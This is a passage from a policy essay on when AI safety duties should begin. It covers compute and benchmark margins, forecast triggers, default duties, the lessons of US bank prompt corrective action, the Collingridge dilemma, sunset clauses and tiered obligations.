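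The main drawback of a wide margin is that duties may apply long before anyone needs them. With tests every 90 days, the margin of 2.8 corresponds to 164 days of progress. If progress slowed to one doubling a year, the company would be subject to the duties for about 18 months before its models became dangerous. If ability doubled every 60 days, its models would use up the margin in 89 days, and the safeguards could come 75 days late. A regulator would therefore do better to keep the number of days fixed and recalculate the margin as the pace changes.

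A model's capabilities can also jump between tests. Pistillo and colleagues report that improvements made after training can raise capabilities as much as a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute would, and they suggest a "safety buffer" to allow for this. If regulators considered models trained with 10^26 operations dangerous, a thirtyfold buffer would start oversight at about 3.3 × 10^24, well below the EU's current threshold of 10^25.

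### Forecast triggers

Some safeguards take too long to build for a warning level to help. If protection against state-level thieves took two years to install, the warning level would have to be about 100 times below the dangerous one, given a doubling time of 110 days (2^(730/110)), and almost every model would reach it. A forecast trigger avoids this problem by starting the duty when someone expects the capability within a certain period.

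Forecasts work well for things a company controls. The EU's two-week notice period can start when a provider knows that a planned run will exceed the threshold, and Ball and Ramakrishnan's rule counts planned spending. A regulator can check both plans against budgets and contracts. Capabilities are much harder to forecast, and a company can avoid a duty by predicting weaker ones. Anthropic's determination in November 2026 did the opposite, but outsiders still can't check the forecast behind it.

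A single forecast is almost impossible to prove wrong. If a company puts the chance of a capability at 20 percent and the capability appears, the company may have been biased or just unlucky. Suppose it keeps saying 20 percent when the true chance is 40 percent. An auditor who accepts a 5 percent risk of a false accusation needs about 30 independent forecasts to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the bias. A company that makes two forecasts a year for each of three thresholds would take five years to make 30, and it would probably have redefined the thresholds by then. A predicted capability may also fail to appear because people acted on the forecast, for example by pausing the work that would have produced it.

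A regulator could use a formula, such as extrapolating the last year of test scores, to avoid judging the company's opinion. Anyone with the scores could repeat the calculation, but the formula would miss a change in the trend, which is when an early duty matters most. The regulator could instead require named staff to give dated probability estimates, which would help to settle cases like Anthropic's. It would penalise a company for concealing these estimates, whether or not they proved accurate.

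### Duties that apply until the developer shows they are unnecessary

Under most rules, a developer saves money while the evidence about a capability is unclear, because it doesn't yet have to install safeguards. A default duty removes that saving by requiring the safeguards from the start and letting the developer remove them only if it shows that its model lacks the capability.

Suppose safeguards cost $2 million a month, a thorough evaluation costs $3 million, and there is a 70 percent chance that the model lacks the dangerous ability. Without the evaluation, the question would stay open for another six months. Under an ordinary rule, which requires safeguards only once the ability is confirmed, a developer that tests now pays $3 million and has a 30 percent chance of paying for six extra months of safeguards. Those extra months add $3.6 million on average, so the developer saves an average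 of $6.6 million by not testing. Under a default duty, which requires safeguards until an evaluation shows that the ability is absent, the same evaluation has a 70 percent chance of saving $12 million, so testing leaves the developer $5.4 million better off on average.

Anthropic's 2025 policy put the burden of proof on the company in roughly this way, and EU law puts it on a provider that contests its model's classification.

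The main difficulty is that tests can show that a model has an ability much more easily than they can show that it lacks one, as Pistillo and colleagues point out. If a model fails n independent attempts at a task, evaluators can be 95 percent confident only that its chance of success is below about 3/n. They need about 300 straight failures to show that the chance is below 1 percent, and a user who made 100 attempts at a 1 percent chance each would still have a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. These figures also apply only to the tools and instructions the evaluators used. The developer would have to repeat at least some of the testing after every substantial update, whereas a medicine normally stays the same after approval.

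A default duty also removes a developer's reason to put off testing, but gives it a reason to test quickly and badly, because a weak test is more likely to find nothing. Regulators would therefore have to set a minimum standard for the tests or let someone other than the developer run them. If no test can meet the standard, the duty stays in place indefinitely, even for harmless models.

### Automatic triggers in American banking

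American bank regulators have used automatic triggers for more than thirty years. In the 1980s, regulators let many insolvent savings institutions stay open in the hope that they would recover, which made the eventual losses larger. Congress responded in 1991 with prompt corrective action, which ties a regulator's response to a bank's capital (the amount by which its assets exceed its debts).

The law sorts banks into five categories by their capital. An undercapitalised bank must limit its growth and submit a plan to restore its capital. A significantly undercapitalised one may have to sell shares or replace its managers. Once a bank's tangible equity falls to 2 percent of its assets, regulators must normally close it or take it over within 90 days. Congress intended these steps to make regulators less likely to delay because of lobbying or the hope that a bank would recover.

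The trigger depends on reported capital, which lags because a bad loan reduces it only when the bank recognises the loss. Suppose a bank has $100 million in home loans, $92 million in deposits and $8 million in capital. Borrowers will never repay $10 million of the loans, but the bank has written off only $2 million. The bank therefore reports capital of $6 million, or 6.1 percent of its remaining assets, above the 5 percent then required of a well-capitalised bank. Counting the full loss, its debts exceed its assets by $2 million.

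From 2008 to 2013, 489 insured banks failed, costing the federal deposit insurance fund about $73 billion. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed prompt corrective action in 2011 and concluded that it had not prevented widespread losses to the fund. Every bank that had come under the system for lack of capital since 2007 and then failed had caused a loss. Problems with earnings and loan quality had usually appeared before capital fell, so the GAO recommended that regulators consider triggers based on measures other than capital. Regulators also told the GAO that the system had encouraged some banks to raise capital and had made closures more orderly.

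The inspectors general of three agencies reached a similar view that year. The automatic part of the law had worked roughly as written, and regulators had promptly closed critically undercapitalised banks, but it took effect too late to prevent large losses. Regulators had also made little use of a separate, discretionary power to act on poor management and bad loans before capital fell.

Officials could also interfere with the trigger. In May 2008 a regulator let the California lender IndyMac count $18 million from its parent company as if it had arrived by the end of March, which kept the bank classified as well capitalised. IndyMac failed in July, at a cost to the deposit insurance fund of more than $10 billion. Silicon Valley Bank was also officially well capitalised until just before it failed in March 2023. A year later, the GAO asked Congress to consider requiring triggers that don't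 depend on capital.

An AI law that automatically imposed safeguards at a certain benchmark score could fail in much the same way, because the company could still choose how hard to test, just as a bank can choose when to recognise a loss. Early measures, such as test scores for unreleased models, would make better triggers than evidence of harm. But they produce more false alarms, which is one reason regulators hesitate to tie strict consequences to them.

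### The case for waiting

David Collingridge described the underlying problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). As Liu summarises the Collingridge dilemma, a technology is easiest to shape before people fully know its consequences, and harder to control once those consequences are visible and society depends on it. Collingridge gave the example of an early twentieth-century British royal commission on the motor car, which considered dust from unsurfaced roads the most serious problem. A strict law then might have reduced the dust and done nothing about crashes or exhaust fumes.

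Early AI rules could rely on the wrong measure. Companies would then adapt to it, for example by keeping their models just below a compute threshold. Banks did something similar before 2008. Regulators required $8 of capital for every $100 of ordinary business loans but only $1.60 for highly rated mortgage securities. This gave banks a strong reason to hold the securities, many of which turned out to be much riskier than their ratings implied.

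Early duties also burden developers of harmless models. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is 165 models above the EU's threshold by the end of 2028. If five were dangerous, the duties would also apply to 160 harmless ones. Large companies can spread the cost over many customers, but a small one may decide not to build a model. Regulators would also have less time for the five dangerous models.

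Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct. Revising rules periodically is one way to do this. Pistillo and colleagues cite a survey in which every federal agency said that reviewing old rules had led to improvements at least some of the time, and agencies were more likely to carry out reviews when they had a fixed interval. For AI, the interval would have to be short, because the compute needed for a given ability could fall by a factor of more than 200 in three years. But frequent changes also make long training runs harder to plan, because companies need to know which rules will apply when a run ends.

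A sunset clause goes further by ending a rule on a set date unless legislators renew it. It protects companies from a mistaken rule that nobody repeals, but it can also end a useful one by accident. An American law that protected companies when they shared information about cyberattacks had wide support, but it expired during the government shutdown in October 2025, and Congress revived it about six weeks later. A safer version would require a public review before the date and keep the rule in force until legislators had voted.

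Tiered duties address the burden more directly, by starting with light duties and saving heavier ones for stronger evidence. As an invented example, suppose 100 models a year cross a compute threshold, 15 of them reach a warning level and 3 reach the dangerous level.

| Tier | Models | Cost per model | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice and basic tests above the compute threshold | 100 | $50,000 | $5 million |
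| Thorough tests and preparation of safeguards at the warning level | 15 | $2 million | $30 million |
| Full safeguards at the dangerous level | 3 | $20 million | $60 million |

The three tiers cost $95 million in total, compared with $2 billion for full safeguards on all 100 models. The saving depends on tests that can distinguish the 15 models from the other 85. If the tests are poor, a dangerous model may stay in the cheapest tier, and its developer has no reason to object. Regulators could reduce that risk by adding a default duty to the tiers, so that a model moves up a tier unless its developer produces good evidence that it belongs where it is.
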